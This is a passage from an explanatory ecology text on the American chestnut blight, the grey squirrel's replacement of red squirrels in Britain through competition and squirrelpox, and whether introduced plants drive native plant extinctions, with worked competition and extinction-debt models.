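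The fungus does not infect the roots, so new shoots grow from the base of the trunk. After some years the fungus enters a shoot through cracks or injuries in its bark, and the shoot dies back. The roots may then sprout again. An estimated 431 million stems survive as seedlings and sprouts, about a tenth of the number that died. They rarely flower and almost never produce viable seed before the blight returns.

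The American chestnut is therefore functionally extinct, although the species survives. Its loss changed how nutrients move through the forest and reduced how many animals the forest could support. Insects that ate only chestnut were at greater risk than the tree. Several small moths, including the American chestnut moth and the chestnut ermine moth, may have died out after the mature trees disappeared. These extinctions are hard to confirm because few people look for tiny moths. At least one species, the chestnut clearwing, turned up again decades after the blight.

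### Attempts to restore the chestnut

Chinese and Japanese chestnuts resist the blight much better than the American species. Since the 1920s breeders have crossed them with American trees, but the first hybrids competed poorly in forests. Breeders later crossed hybrids back to American chestnuts over several generations to recover the American tree's height and form. *Optimizing genomic selection* found that resistance depends on many genes, so trees with more American ancestry tended to be less resistant. Breeding a resistant tree therefore takes more than moving one Asian gene into an otherwise American tree.

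Another approach uses a gene for oxalate oxidase, an enzyme that breaks down the fungus's acid. In a laboratory test on chestnut leaves, the fungus killed less tissue when the gene was active enough. Researchers at the State University of New York applied for permission to distribute trees with the gene. The American Chestnut Foundation withdrew its support in December 2023, after learning that the trees in its tests came from a different line from the one named in the application and finding that many had performed poorly. The university continued, and in 2025 the US Department of Agriculture published a draft assessment that favoured lifting its restrictions on the tree.

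Some European chestnut forests have recovered with help from a virus that infects and weakens the blight fungus. A tree can often survive the weakened fungus, and its cankers heal. Using the virus against blight has had only limited success in the United States.

### Why the outcomes differed

The blight fungus crossed nearly all of the chestnut's range in about 50 years, but because that range was so large, the species had billions of trees to begin with. If a tenth of the hosts survive a disease, a population of 4.2 billion falls to 420 million, while a population of 500 falls to 50, few enough to die out by chance. Many honeycreepers live on a single island, and the ʻakikiki lived only in the forests of Kauaʻi.

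Differences in carriers explain less, because neither disease was likely to disappear as its victims became scarce. White-eyes and tolerant honeycreepers sustain malaria in Hawaii. The chestnut fungus can also live on oaks, usually without killing them, and new chestnut shoots give it fresh hosts every year.

The more important difference is that honeycreepers are safe from malaria only where it is cold, while chestnut roots are safe from blight wherever the tree grows. Warming can therefore eliminate the birds' refuge, but it does not by itself expose the roots to the fungus.

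Honeycreepers can breed normally in their cold forest refuge, whereas a surviving chestnut root can usually produce only shoots that die young. A chestnut with slightly better resistance therefore leaves few or no offspring to inherit it, so natural selection can do little to spread resistance. A bird that survives malaria can breed the next year, which may be how lowland ʻamakihi became tolerant.

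Lifespan also affects how soon an extinction becomes visible. Small birds live only for years, so a sharp fall in adult survival can eliminate a population within about a decade, as seems to have happened to the ʻakikiki. Some chestnut roots are still sending up shoots a century after the blight killed their trunks. The chestnut may carry an extinction debt, because a root that dies before any of its shoots sets seed is not replaced.

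## Grey and red squirrels in Britain

The grey squirrel (*Sciurus carolinensis*), introduced to Britain from North America, competes with the native red squirrel (*Sciurus vulgaris*) for food and infects it with squirrelpox, a virus that usually kills reds but rarely harms greys. This is the best-known case of an introduced competitor replacing a native mammal, but the virus makes it harder to tell how much competition contributes.

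The replacement of red squirrels by greys is local. According to *Finite element analysis of feeding in red and gray squirrels*, the red squirrel lives across Europe and northern Asia and has the largest range of any species in its genus. If Britain lost all its red squirrels, the species would be locally extinct, but worldwide counts of extinct species would not change. Britain had its own subspecies, but most of today's British populations have ancestors from continental Europe.

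### The spread of the greys

People released grey squirrels in Britain for several decades from 1876. Red squirrels had already almost disappeared from Scotland in the 18th century, probably because of forest clearance, a colder climate and perhaps disease. People then restocked Scotland with reds from England and Scandinavia. Britain's red squirrel numbers peaked around 1900, fell slowly at first and dropped steeply from the 1920s.

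Reds can decline without greys, as the earlier crash shows, but the later decline followed the greys from place to place. Kenward and Holm's *What future for British red squirrels* (1989) describes the reds' range shrinking sharply in the 1940s and 1950s as greys colonised larger areas. According to Walsh's *England Red Squirrel Recovery Strategy* (2026), reds may have lost up to 95 per cent of their former range in Great Britain. In England they survive mainly in the north, with small populations on the Isle of Wight and the islands of Poole Harbour.

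The British government's *Grey squirrel policy statement* estimates that there are 2.7 million grey squirrels in Great Britain and 38,900 red squirrels in England. In *Red squirrel conservation*, the UK Squirrel Accord, which coordinates squirrel conservation across the country, puts the number of reds in the whole UK at roughly 287,000, down from a high of about 3.5 million. About three-quarters of the remaining reds are in Scotland.

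Population estimates for reds are very uncertain. Wildlife Online's *Squirrel Population* traces the 287,000 figure to a 2018 review and gives a 1995 review's estimate of 161,000. Greys were displacing reds in several regions during those years, so the higher figure is poor evidence of a recovery. The 2018 review's lead author called the uncertainty in its mammal estimates "unacceptably high", according to the University of Sussex's *British mammals' fight for survival*.

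### How greys compete with reds

Greys first replaced reds in areas dominated by oak woodland. Kenward and Holm attribute this to diet. Greys evolved mainly in deciduous woods and digest acorns more efficiently than reds, which live among conifers in most of their range. A good acorn crop therefore feeds many more greys than reds. Greys may also steal seeds that reds have buried for the winter.

Grey squirrels seem to harm reds mostly by competing for resources. Field studies cited in *Disease threats posed by alien species* (Rushton, Lurz and colleagues, 2005) found that competition with greys mainly reduces the number of young reds that join the population, while the adults stay until they die. The paper also reports that the two species may feed peacefully in the same tree and sometimes use the same nests at different times, although conservation groups often describe greys as larger and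 more aggressive, a description that suggests interference competition.

This kind of competition works slowly. Rushton and colleagues use a death rate of 23 per cent a year for adult red squirrels. At that rate, if no young survived to replace the adults, a population of 1,000 would take about 18 years to fall below ten.

The outcome of competition between grey and red squirrels depends on the trees. In their model, Howell, White and colleagues (2024, *Immune interactions and heterogeneity in transmission drives the pathogen-mediated invasion*) count each grey as 1.6 reds when calculating crowding for reds, and each red as 0.61 greys when calculating crowding for greys. A species stops increasing when this combined density reaches the density at which the wood could support that species alone. The first two rows of the table are the densities they assume, and the last two follow from those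 densities.

| Squirrels per square kilometre | Conifer forest | Mostly broadleaved wood |
|---|---|---|
| Reds, if living alone | 23 | 60 |
| Greys, if living alone | 10 | 80 |
| Greys needed to stop a few reds increasing | 14 | 38 |
| Reds needed to stop a few greys increasing | 16 | 131 |

Reds can no longer replace their losses once greys reach 40 per square kilometre, and in broadleaved woods greys can reach 80. Reds never become common enough there to keep greys out. In conifers, greys reach only 10 per square kilometre, too few to displace the reds, while 23 reds per square kilometre are enough to keep greys out. Real forests are less clear-cut, and Bryce, Johnson and MacDonald (2003) note in *Can niche use in red and grey squirrels offer clues* that some reds persist for long periods beside greys in mainly coniferous forest.

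### Squirrelpox

Infected red squirrels develop ulcers and scabs around their eyes and mouths, which can stop them eating. Most die within two weeks, but a few survive. *Detection of squirrel poxvirus by nested and real-time PCR* reports that one of four reds recovered in an experiment, and that only one grey was known to have fallen ill from the virus.

Grey squirrels are the reservoir host of squirrelpox virus. In established populations in England and Wales, between 42 and 100 per cent of greys had antibodies to the virus. Howell and colleagues describe a study at Ness Botanic Gardens, near Liverpool, in which about a quarter of greys carried the virus at any one time. Greys there were repeatedly reinfected, even when they had antibodies.

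The virus probably came from North America with the greys, but its early history in Britain is unclear. Reds have had epidemics of a pox-like disease since the 1900s, yet the first confirmed case was in Norfolk in 1980. Wildlife Online's *What is squirrel pox & when did it arrive in Britain?* adds that in some regions the disease seems to have arrived several years before the greys. Greys had replaced reds in large parts of England by 1980, so biologists can only infer how much the virus contributed there.

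In 2008 squirrelpox virus killed about 90 per cent of the reds at two sites near Formby, on the coast of north-west England, where greys were scarce because managers kept them out. The virus then died out locally and the reds returned to their earlier density. Howell and colleagues estimate that the virus can persist among reds alone only where there are at least 32 per square kilometre. A red population can therefore survive a devastating outbreak, provided that greys do not move in afterwards.

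### How much the virus speeds up replacement

The virus kills red squirrels within two weeks, so people see few sick ones however many die. Mainly for this reason, biologists for years did not treat it as a major cause of the reds' decline. Tompkins, White and Boots (2003) reassessed its role with a mathematical model in *Ecological replacement of native red squirrels by invasive greys driven by disease*. When Howell and colleagues reran that model, greys replaced reds in about 15 years through competition alone and in about seven years when they also carried the virus. Only the version with the virus matched the speed of replacement that naturalists had recorded in Norfolk.

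Rushton and colleagues modelled the decline of red squirrels in Cumbria, in north-west England, without including competition. Greys spread rapidly there in the 1990s. Reds occupied about 240 squares, each two kilometres wide, until 1997, but fewer than 50 by 2002. In the model, greys harmed reds only by infecting them with squirrelpox, and reds declined at much the same rate as they had in Cumbria. The team had no measurements of how often squirrels met or how easily they infected each other, so it tried 100 combinations of values and kept the one that fitted best. The virus could therefore have caused the whole decline, but the study doesn't rule out that competition contributed.

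Field records from Cumbria also point to the virus, though less directly. Greys were already present in 11 of the 13 squares where people found sick reds. On average, greys had arrived about three years before the disease appeared. However, sick reds were not significantly more common in squares where greys had tested positive for antibodies. The records came largely from public sightings and dead animals, so they may omit many infections.

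Rushton and colleagues also compared how much ground reds lost each year in four regions. Reds lost 76 square kilometres a year in Cumbria and 92 in Norfolk, where the virus was present, but only 4.4 in Scotland and 3.6 in Italy, where it was absent. They concluded that the virus makes the decline 17 to 25 times faster. The UK Squirrel Accord now says that the virus kills off a population 25 times faster than competition alone, and the University of Edinburgh says in *Deadly virus confirmed in red squirrel population* (2026) that greys replace reds about 20 times as fast when it is present.

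Four numbers are not enough to support either statement. The comparison uses raw areas, so a region with more red squirrels to lose, or a longer front between the two species, would show a faster decline with or without the virus. Rushton and colleagues acknowledge that differences in habitat probably contributed. In the model by Tompkins and colleagues, which holds such differences constant, the virus roughly doubles the speed at which grey squirrels replace reds. The true effect probably varies from place to place, but doubling is the better supported figure for a single wood.

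Howell and colleagues suggest how disease and competition combine. They estimate that reds pass the virus to each other nearly four times as readily as greys do, perhaps because reds have more open sores. In their model, a few infected greys start an epidemic, the reds infect one another and their population collapses, and greys then fill the wood before the reds can recover. The estimate comes from fitting models to data from Formby and Ness, not from direct observation of transmission.

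In this model, the virus also shrank the red squirrels' refuges. Reds survived in a ten-kilometre block of conifers surrounded by broadleaved woods full of greys, but the virus reduced the area they occupied. In a chequerboard of five-kilometre blocks, they survived in all the conifer blocks without the virus, but only in the corner ones with it. They died out in every two-kilometre block, with or without the virus.

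### Replacement without the virus

Squirrelpox is absent from mainland Europe, but greys have replaced reds in northern Italy too. Wauters, Lurz and colleagues (2023), in *Interactions between native and invasive species*, report that reds have disappeared widely from the areas greys colonised in Britain, Ireland and Italy. Reds also lost ground to greys in parts of Scotland before the virus arrived. The Italian and Scottish cases are the best evidence that greys can eliminate reds from a wood without squirrelpox.

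Even in Italy, the effects of competition cannot be completely separated from those of infection. *An Opportunistic Assessment of the Impact of Squirrelpox Disease Outbreaks* reports that greys there have passed a parasitic worm, *Strongyloides robustus*, to reds, and that infected reds survive less well. It still treats competition for food as the main way greys cause reds to decline. The worm would also have to kill many reds to explain the Italian losses by itself.

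The squirrels are therefore evidence that competitors can eliminate a native species, at least locally. The red squirrel is safe as a species because it also lives in conifer forests and on a continent without greys. A squirrel that lived only in English oak woods might well have gone extinct.

### The return of the pine marten

The pine marten, a native predator related to the weasel, is returning to parts of Britain and Ireland. Twining and colleagues reviewed several decades of data and found that greys declined rapidly across whole landscapes as martens recovered. Their evidence suggests that greys are easy prey partly because, unlike reds, they did not evolve with martens, much as many island birds did not evolve with rats or cats. Red squirrel numbers are now recovering in Northern Ireland, which the UK Squirrel Accord attributes to both martens and conservation work.

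Like the removal of rats from islands, this suggests that the invader, not just habitat loss, was keeping the native species scarce. But it doesn't establish whether greys harm reds mainly by eating their food or by spreading the virus, because having fewer greys in a wood reduces both. It is also unclear whether martens will have the same effect in England, where conservationists have reintroduced them in the Forest of Dean, Dartmoor and Exmoor. The government plans to monitor the results.

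### Control, contraceptives and vaccines in 2025 and 2026

Most conservation work still consists of killing greys. Rushton and colleagues calculated that people would have had to kill more than 60 per cent of Cumbria's greys every year to stop the reds' decline. In 2024, volunteers did about 80 per cent of the reported control work in the reds' northern English range. According to the policy statement, effective control has stopped that range from shrinking.

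Natural England's *England Red Squirrel Recovery Strategy* (2026) is less optimistic. It compared 18 strategies using a model of squirrel numbers and disease over 25 years. Reds had a high chance of disappearing from mainland England if present efforts continued or if contraceptives replaced killing. Suppressing greys across the whole country gave reds the best prospects, but it would be expensive and probably unpopular. Regional control combined with moving reds to new sites also looked promising, at lower cost. These findings do not necessarily contradict the government's, since volunteers may be protecting reds now but unable to keep doing so for another 25 years.

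The contraceptive for grey squirrels was still in development in May 2026. The government's Animal and Plant Health Agency has made rats infertile with a version that they eat freely, according to UK Squirrel Accord's *Celebrating progress & world first for fertility control research*. Greys have reacted to it, but the agency is still trying to make it work well enough in them. It is also developing a feeder that weighs each animal and opens only for those as heavy as an adult grey. In October 2025, in *Red squirrel recovery*, the agency announced larger trials of ways to deliver the bait.

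The squirrelpox virus is moving north. Vets first confirmed a death from it in southern Scotland in 2007, and in 2026 they found the second known case in a red squirrel north of the central belt, the populated lowlands between Glasgow and Edinburgh. The University of Edinburgh's *Scottish Squirrel Health* (2026) reports that Scottish reds have extremely low genetic diversity, which may make it harder for them to cope with disease.

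No vaccine is available. *A protective vaccine against the pox virus for red squirrels* (2026) argues that trained workers could trap and inject reds, especially before releasing them into areas they have lost. Petitioners complained to the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, that after two and a half years officials had still not decided how to carry out a promised feasibility study. A vaccine might prevent crashes like the one at Formby, but greys could still replace reds by competing with them for food.

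## Introduced plants and native plants

Grey squirrels show that a competitor can remove a native species from a region. Introduced plants are a much larger test of whether competitors drive species extinct, because thousands of them now grow alongside natives that need the same light, water and soil. Botanists have attributed very few extinctions to introduced plants. They disagree about whether native plants can coexist with them or are dying out too slowly for anyone to have noticed.

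### Thousands of arrivals and few recorded losses

The ecologist Mark Davis pointed out in *Biotic Globalization* (2003) that more than 4,000 introduced plant species had naturalised in North America, but there was no evidence that competition from any of them had driven a native plant extinct. The continent's chestnut forests were destroyed by a fungus rather than by competition from another tree.

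Sax and Gaines found that introduced species had increased the number of plant species on oceanic islands by 104 per cent on average. The increase was 44 per cent on California's Channel Islands and 17 per cent in Californian counties. Hawaii now has about as many plant species as an equal area of mainland Mexico. The islands with the most native plant species also have the most naturalised ones, and the ratio of native to naturalised species is almost exactly one to one.

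That ratio has been rising for as long as botanists have kept records, which suggests that the islands have not filled up. Oceanic islands had 0.07 naturalised species for every native one in 1860, 0.31 in 1900, 0.70 in 1960 and 1.07 in 2000. If the trend continues, there will be about three naturalised species for every two natives by 2060. Native plants can decline severely even as the total number of species grows, because a native species that has fallen from a million plants to fifty still counts as one species.

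*Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* (Downey and Richardson, 2016) found five extinct plants whose Red List entries give alien plants as one of the causes, but no conclusive case in which alien plants were the only cause. Blackburn and his co-authors counted 39 plant extinctions with alien species of any kind among the causes. The two counts used different versions of the Red List, but the gap suggests that other invaders, such as grazing animals, contributed to most of the 39.

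### When two competitors can coexist

The standard model of competition dates from the 1920s and is named after Alfred Lotka and the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra. It extends the logistic equation to two species:

dN/dt = r₁N(1 − (N + αI)/K₁)

dI/dt = r₂I(1 − (I + βN)/K₂)

N is the number of native plants and I is the number of invaders. K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of natives and invaders that the site could support if each grew there alone, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates when they are rare. α is the invader's effect on the native. If α is 0.8, ten invaders crowd the native as much as eight more natives would. β is the native's effect on the invader.

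The two species coexist if each can increase when it is rare and the other is at full strength. For the native, this means that αK₂ must be less than K₁. For the invader, βK₁ must be less than K₂. If both conditions hold, the native settles at

N = (K₁ − αK₂)/(1 − αβ)

Suppose the site could support 1,000 plants of either species, α is 0.8 and β is 0.6. A full population of invaders takes up the room of 800 natives, so the native can still increase when it is rare. The native falls from 1,000 to 200/0.52, or about 385, and the invader settles at about 769. The native loses more than 60 per cent of its numbers but persists indefinitely in the model.

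Several changes would eliminate it.

| Change to the example | Native settles at | Invader settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 385 | 769 |
| α rises to 0.95 | 116 | 930 |
| α rises to 1.1 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Site can support 1,300 invaders | 0 | 1,300 |
| Site can support only 750 natives | 0 | 1,000 |

When the two carrying capacities are equal, the native survives as long as each invading plant crowds it less than another native plant would. Plants may often meet this condition, because two species seldom root at the same depth, grow in the same weeks and need nutrients in the same proportions. The cats in the earlier model had no comparable limit, because rabbits could keep them numerous no matter how few birds remained.

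The equations allow a competitor to eliminate a native species. The squirrel model in the previous section uses the same terms for crowding, and in that model grey squirrels eliminate red squirrels from broadleaved woods.

The last row of the table shows how a competitor can contribute to an extinction without causing it alone. A drought or a herd of goats that reduced the site's capacity for natives from 1,000 to 750 would, on its own, leave a smaller but stable population, but the native dies out if the invader is also present.

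Even a superior competitor may take a long time to eliminate a native plant. With a competition coefficient (α) of 1.1 and a native growth rate of 0.5 a year, the native would take about 85 years to fall from 100 plants to one.

### Equal competitors and ground the invader cannot use

Davis also argued from neutral theory, which the ecologist Stephen Hubbell developed to explain how so many tree species can share a tropical forest. It assumes that every plant, whatever its species, has the same chance of dying and of leaving offspring. In the competition equations, this corresponds to equal capacities with α and β both at 1, the borderline between coexistence and exclusion. The two species' numbers then change only by chance.

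Drift is extremely slow in a large population. In the simplest neutral model of a million plants, a species that starts with 10,000 plants and eventually dies out takes about 46,500 generations on average to do so, compared with about 115 for a species that starts with ten. If introduced plants are roughly equal to native ones, they should therefore take a very long time to eliminate a common native. Davis concluded that competition from introduced species should rarely cause extinctions, unlike predation or habitat loss.

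The argument is weakest for the invaders that worry conservationists most. A vine that smothers a forest, for example, is not an equal competitor there. But a plant that dominates one kind of ground may grow poorly on another, where the native can survive. If poor soil could support 300 natives but only 100 invaders, the native would persist there even if each invader crowded it as much as two natives would.

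California's serpentine soils form from rock rich in heavy metals and are short of nitrogen, phosphorus, calcium and water. *Plant communities in harsh sites are less invaded* reports that many native species that were widespread before annual grasses arrived from the Mediterranean now find refuge on these soils. At one reserve, natives outnumber invasive species on isolated rocky mounds but are outnumbered in the surrounding grassland.

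Downey and Richardson point out that an alien plant can eliminate a native species by itself only if it affects the native's whole range for long enough. An invader is unlikely to cover every place where a widespread native grows. Natives with small ranges are at greater risk, and invaders may still be spreading. *Human impacts, plant invasion, and imperiled plant species in California* (2006) found that exotic plants in California still had small ranges, and predicted that they would spread throughout the state.

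### How harm grows with the invader's numbers

If competitors are less dangerous than predators, the difference should appear long before any extinction. Bradley, Laginhas and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling the abundance–impact relationship for invasive species*, tested this with 1,258 datasets from 201 papers. Each dataset included measurements of the native species at four or more levels of the invader's abundance. The team rescaled the data to make the studies comparable and fitted a curve to each, which showed whether harm increased steadily with the invader's abundance or occurred mostly at low abundance.

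They then grouped the results by whether the invader was above, level with or below the native in the food chain. The community figures combine measures such as the number of species and how evenly individual plants or animals were divided among those species.

| Invader's position in the food chain | Average fall in native populations | Average fall in native communities | When the harm came |
|---|---|---|---|
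| Above the native, such as a predator | 44% | 52% | Mostly while the invader was still scarce |
| Level with the native, such as a competitor | 20% | 28% | Steadily in communities, faster at first in populations |
| Below the native, such as a food plant | No consistent change | No consistent change | No consistent pattern |

Invaders above the native species in the food chain did about twice as much harm as competitors. When alien plants competed with native plants, the harm grew steadily with the number of alien plants. Halving that number should recover about half of the loss, but halving the number of an abundant predator might achieve little, because the first few animals do most of the damage.

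A steady average decline in native plants can hide large differences between species. Downey and Richardson describe a study of lantana, an ornamental shrub that has invaded Australian forests. Ferns declined once lantana covered 30 per cent of the ground, while trees and shrubs showed no clear threshold. *Intra‐ and Inter‐Specific Ecological Impacts Vary Across a Gradient of Abundance* found that most harm from an introduced grass on an American prairie rose in proportion to its cover, but legumes had already suffered their full loss when the grass covered no more than 15 per cent of the ground. An invader that seems fairly harmless on average could still eliminate the most sensitive native plants around it.

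Bradley and colleagues also found that invaders affected the number of native species less than they affected how evenly individuals were spread among those species. Common species may lose many plants before any species disappears. Species loss appeared to speed up when invaders became very abundant, but this effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

Thakur, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined 775 studies in *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* and found that the longer an invasive plant had been present, the more it had reduced native plant diversity. Lower native plant diversity was among the most consistent effects of invasion they found. Competition from invasive plants therefore seems to do more harm over time, so the number of past extinctions is a poor guide to the final loss. Neither synthesis measured extinction.

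### Extinction debt in California

A native plant can survive in its refuges for a long time and still be heading for extinction. Small populations sometimes die out after a drought or a year of poor seed production, and the species persists only if seeds from elsewhere start new populations often enough. An invader that fills the ground between refuges may prevent this recolonization even if it never enters the refuges.

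In *Plant invasions and extinction debts* (2013), the ecologists Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine studied this process at Sedgwick Reserve, near Santa Barbara. They sowed plots with native plants, including *Lasthenia californica*, a small yellow daisy. Live Science reports that the seedlings did poorly where introduced grasses such as wild oats dominated. The researchers then used their measurements to model how native populations die out and start again across the landscape.

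In an earlier conference paper, Gilbert and Levine (2010, *Transforming Landscapes*) estimated that the best ground produced up to three times as much seed as poor ground, but was also the most heavily invaded. Natives had also lost scattered populations between their better sites. Those populations could not sustain themselves, but they had passed on seeds, and their loss had cut the rate at which some species colonised new sites by up to 90 per cent.

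A simpler model than theirs shows why a cut of that size matters. Let p be the share of suitable patches that a native occupies. Each year it changes by

cp(1 − p) − ep

where c is the rate at which occupied patches seed empty ones and e is the rate at which local populations die out. The species persists only if c is greater than e. Suppose e is 0.02, so a population lasts 50 years on average, and c is 0.1. The native then occupies 80 of every 100 patches. If an invader reduces c by 90 per cent, to 0.01, the native is bound to die out. After a century, though, it would still occupy about 20 of the 100 patches, and it would take some 380 years to fall to one.

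A botanist surveying those patches a century after the invasion would record no extinction. Gilbert and Levine concluded that in many parts of the world, too little time has passed since invasion for its full effect on native plants to show. Scientific American's *How Invasive Species (Slowly) Push Plants Toward Extinction* quotes Richardson making the same point.

Their prediction comes from a model and assumes that conditions stay as they are. Nobody has yet observed the delayed extinctions it predicts. In the University of Toronto's *Invading species can extinguish native plants*, Gilbert suggests creating new patches that are too poor for the invaders, to connect the surviving native populations. In the simple model, anything that raised c above 0.02 again would save the species, even a century later.

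### Six thresholds on the way to extinction

Downey and Richardson think arguing over extinctions alone obscures how much harm alien plants have done. They mark a native plant's decline with six thresholds.

| Threshold | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Deaths exceed new plants, so a population is shrinking |
| 2 | At least one population has no living plants, but seeds or dormant roots remain in the soil |
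| 3 | At least one population has lost its seeds too |
| 4 | No living plants remain anywhere in the wild, but some soil still holds seeds |
| 5 | The species survives only in cultivation or in seed stores |
| 6 | The species is extinct |

They find abundant evidence that alien plants push natives over the first two thresholds, and some evidence for the third. At a New Zealand site invaded by old man's beard, a climbing clematis, researchers could not find 24 per cent of the native plant species again after 26 years. The losses included 37 per cent of the herbs and populations of at least four threatened species, but none of the tall trees. In Australia, ground invaded by an introduced lawn grass held the seeds of fewer native species.

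Any population that shrinks has crossed the first threshold, but many shrinking populations recover or settle at a lower level, as the native does in the competition example. A species that crosses the first threshold will therefore not necessarily reach the sixth. The framework is most useful for the third and fourth thresholds, where a species has lost whole populations and the seeds that might have replaced them.

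Downey and Richardson also counted 482 plants on the Red List with alien plants among their threats. Of these, 345 are officially threatened, 43 are Near Threatened and 94 are Least Concern. Their table lists only 183 of the 482 as declining, although they write that most of the plants are. The trend is unknown for 222. Among the 260 with a known trend, 70 per cent are declining.

### Why plant extinctions are hard to record

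It is difficult to establish that a plant is extinct because the seeds of some species can survive in soil for centuries, and botanists rarely sample them. In Mauritius, two plants that had seemed extinct, with no records for more than 50 years, reappeared after conservationists cleared the alien plants. Such cases suggest that some presumed extinctions are false, and that alien plants can suppress a native plant so completely that it appears extinct.

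The causes are as poorly recorded as the losses. For 59 per cent of the 482 plants, the Red List entry gives the cause only as "weeds" or something equally vague. A global review of the effects of invasive plants covered only 135 of the roughly 2,500 species that Pyšek and colleagues estimate to be invasive. The most sensitive native plants may also have disappeared before anyone studied them.

Conservation work could be hiding some of the harm. Land managers have spent decades clearing the worst invasive plants, and Downey and Richardson argue that this has probably prevented extinctions, though they don't estimate how many. These gaps make it likely that more plants have gone extinct than the five on record, but they don't show that the true number is close to the number of animal species lost to predators.

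### Invaders that change fire and soil

Some introduced plants change fire patterns or soils as well as competing with native plants. Cheatgrass, a Eurasian annual, has spread across the dry interior of the western United States. It dies and dries out early in summer and carries fire between native shrubs that were once too far apart to burn together. Sagebrush does not resprout after a fire, so frequent fires can turn shrubland into grassland. In Hawaii, the introduced firetree adds nitrogen to young volcanic soils, which can help other introduced plants that need richer soil.

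In the competition model, an invader like this both crowds the native and lowers the site's capacity for it. The native in the example survives 1,000 competitors, but it would disappear if the invader's fires also reduced the site's capacity for natives below 800. The fires could also spread into a refuge where the grass grows too badly to colonise.

Thakur and colleagues found that invasive plants' effects on the soil's physical and chemical properties tended to weaken as invasions aged, while the loss of native plants grew. Extinctions caused by changes in fire or soil would be poor evidence about competition, because the invader would have destroyed the native plant's habitat as well as used up its resources.

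### How far the lack of extinctions reassures

Sax and Gaines raised the problem of extinction debt themselves, five years before Gilbert and Levine published their model. They described three possible futures for island plants. If islands can hold many more species than they do now, newcomers will keep arriving and few natives will die out. If established plants increasingly keep newcomers out, few species will arrive and few will die out. If islands already hold more species than they can sustain, newcomers will keep arriving and many natives will die out, perhaps over hundreds or thousands of years.

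The steady rise in naturalised species seems to count against the second future. Sax and Gaines were more cautious, because people may be introducing plants at an increasing rate. If so, a steady rise would mean that each new species had a smaller chance of establishing. Nobody had counted the introductions. Many more plants could still naturalise, since New Zealand alone grows over 22,000 exotic species that have not yet done so.

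Sax and Gaines observed that new arrivals have seldom displaced either natives or earlier arrivals, which is evidence against the third future. On Lord Howe Island, off eastern Australia, only 4 of the 183 plant species that naturalised have since disappeared. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because an extinction debt would mainly affect natives confined to shrinking patches, whereas naturalised plants have already shown that they can establish themselves in new places. Sax and Gaines accepted that their data could not show which future was more likely.

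Bradley and colleagues object that Sax and Gaines, in their earlier work on rising species numbers, studied invaders that were still becoming established and had not yet spread and done their harm. The objection is fair about species numbers, but it does not explain the centuries of coexistence in North America, though a delay of several hundred years could.

Downey and Richardson reject the comparison between plants and animals as "seriously misleading". They argue that predators search for their victims and kill them quickly, while plants die slowly and leave seeds. These differences are good reasons not to treat plant extinctions as a direct measure of harm. They also imply that competition between plants should cause fewer extinctions than predation within the same period, which supports the finding as a description of the past.

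Both sides need better evidence on which native plants invaders harm most. Sax and Gaines note that invaders will cause fewer extinctions if they mainly reduce common natives rather than rare ones. *Invasion intensity influences scale-dependent effects of an exotic species* found that a moderate invasion of redstem filaree, a small Eurasian herb, in the Arizona desert most harmed common natives with small seeds. Where filaree was denser, it also harmed rare natives.

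## Whether invaders cause the decline or follow it

Introduced plants often dominate land that people have ploughed, overgrazed or stopped burning. If native plants are scarce there, the introduced plants may have crowded them out, or the change in land use may have killed the native plants and made room for the introduced ones. Ecologists call the introduced plants drivers of the decline in the first case and passengers in the second. Removing passengers costs money and does little to help the native plants.

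### Why surveys cannot settle it

Didham, Tylianakis and colleagues (2005), in *Are invasive species the drivers of ecological change?*, point out that much of the evidence against invaders is a correlation between abundant invaders and scarce natives in places that people had already damaged. Suppose ploughing a meadow kills most of its native plants and lets weeds in. A survey of many meadows would then find the fewest natives where the weeds were thickest, even if no weed had harmed a native. Even where invaders now outnumber natives nine to one, observation alone cannot show whether they drove the natives out or moved in afterwards.

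Measuring other damage as well as the invader helps to separate their effects. In New England, the decline of rare native plants depended on how people had disturbed and managed each site, not on the presence of invasive plants alone. But the other damage may have happened long ago. Habitat damage, overharvesting and pollution had reduced North America's native freshwater mussels for decades before zebra mussels arrived, and some ecologists doubt that zebra mussels would have had the same effect on healthy populations.

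Removing the invader is a more direct test. MacDougall and Turkington (2005) describe two models in *Are invasive species the drivers or passengers of change in degraded ecosystems?* In the driver model, competition from the invader limits or excludes native species, so they should increase after its removal. In the passenger model, something else, such as a change in burning or a shortage of seed, limits the natives more than the invader does, so removing it should make little difference.

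### Two grasses in an oak savanna

MacDougall and Turkington tested the two models in a Garry oak savanna in south-western British Columbia. Only 1 to 5 per cent of this habitat remains, and people have long suppressed the fires that used to keep it open. Introduced plants make up about a third of the region's plant species but 80 to 90 per cent of the savanna's plant material by weight.

Two introduced grasses, smooth meadow-grass and cock's-foot, covered roughly 50 to 80 per cent of the ground. For three years, the researchers mowed the grasses in some plots, weeded them out by the roots in others, and left a third set untreated for comparison.

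Of 79 native and introduced plant species, 36 declined or did not respond when the grass cover was reduced. Many of the others grew or reproduced better. Native wildflowers already in the plots filled most of the space, but few new perennials of any kind established. In plots with deep soil, the natives' share of the vegetation did not rise significantly.

The researchers also sowed native seeds. Some seedlings survived even under thick grass, though more survived where the grass was gone. Some native plants were therefore scarce partly because their seeds were not reaching the plots. The grasses even helped in one respect, by holding back shrubs and trees that might have turned the savanna into woodland.

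MacDougall and Turkington concluded that the passenger model better explained the grasses' dominance, though they said the grasses had substantial combined effects on other plants. One of their reasons was that the plants least like the grasses, such as wildflowers and woody plants, responded most to the treatments. If the grasses dominated by outcompeting other plants for resources, the plants most like them should have gained most from their removal. This argument is not very strong, because a tall grass can shade a short wildflower however different they are. MacDougall's thesis, *Joint effects of competition, recruitment limitation, and fire suppression* (2004), found that smooth meadow-grass dominates by limiting light. It also found that removing the grasses greatly increased the cover of native wildflowers, and concluded that competition and dispersal together shaped the savanna.

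Competition may not even have been the main limit on the native plants. In the same kind of meadow, *Herbivory more limiting than competition on early and established native plants* (Gonzales and Arcese, 2008) found that plant-eating animals limited the natives more than competition did.

An invader may have caused a decline even if natives do not recover after its removal. Yurkonis, Meiners and Wacholder (2005) found that invaders reduced the number of plant species in a community mainly by stopping new ones from colonising, and less by eliminating existing ones. An invader that did this for decades could leave no native plants or seeds nearby. Natives would then not return after its removal, and the invader would look like a passenger. Didham and colleagues add that an invader can change a place irreversibly, for instance by altering how often it burns.

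### Fire ants in a Florida forest

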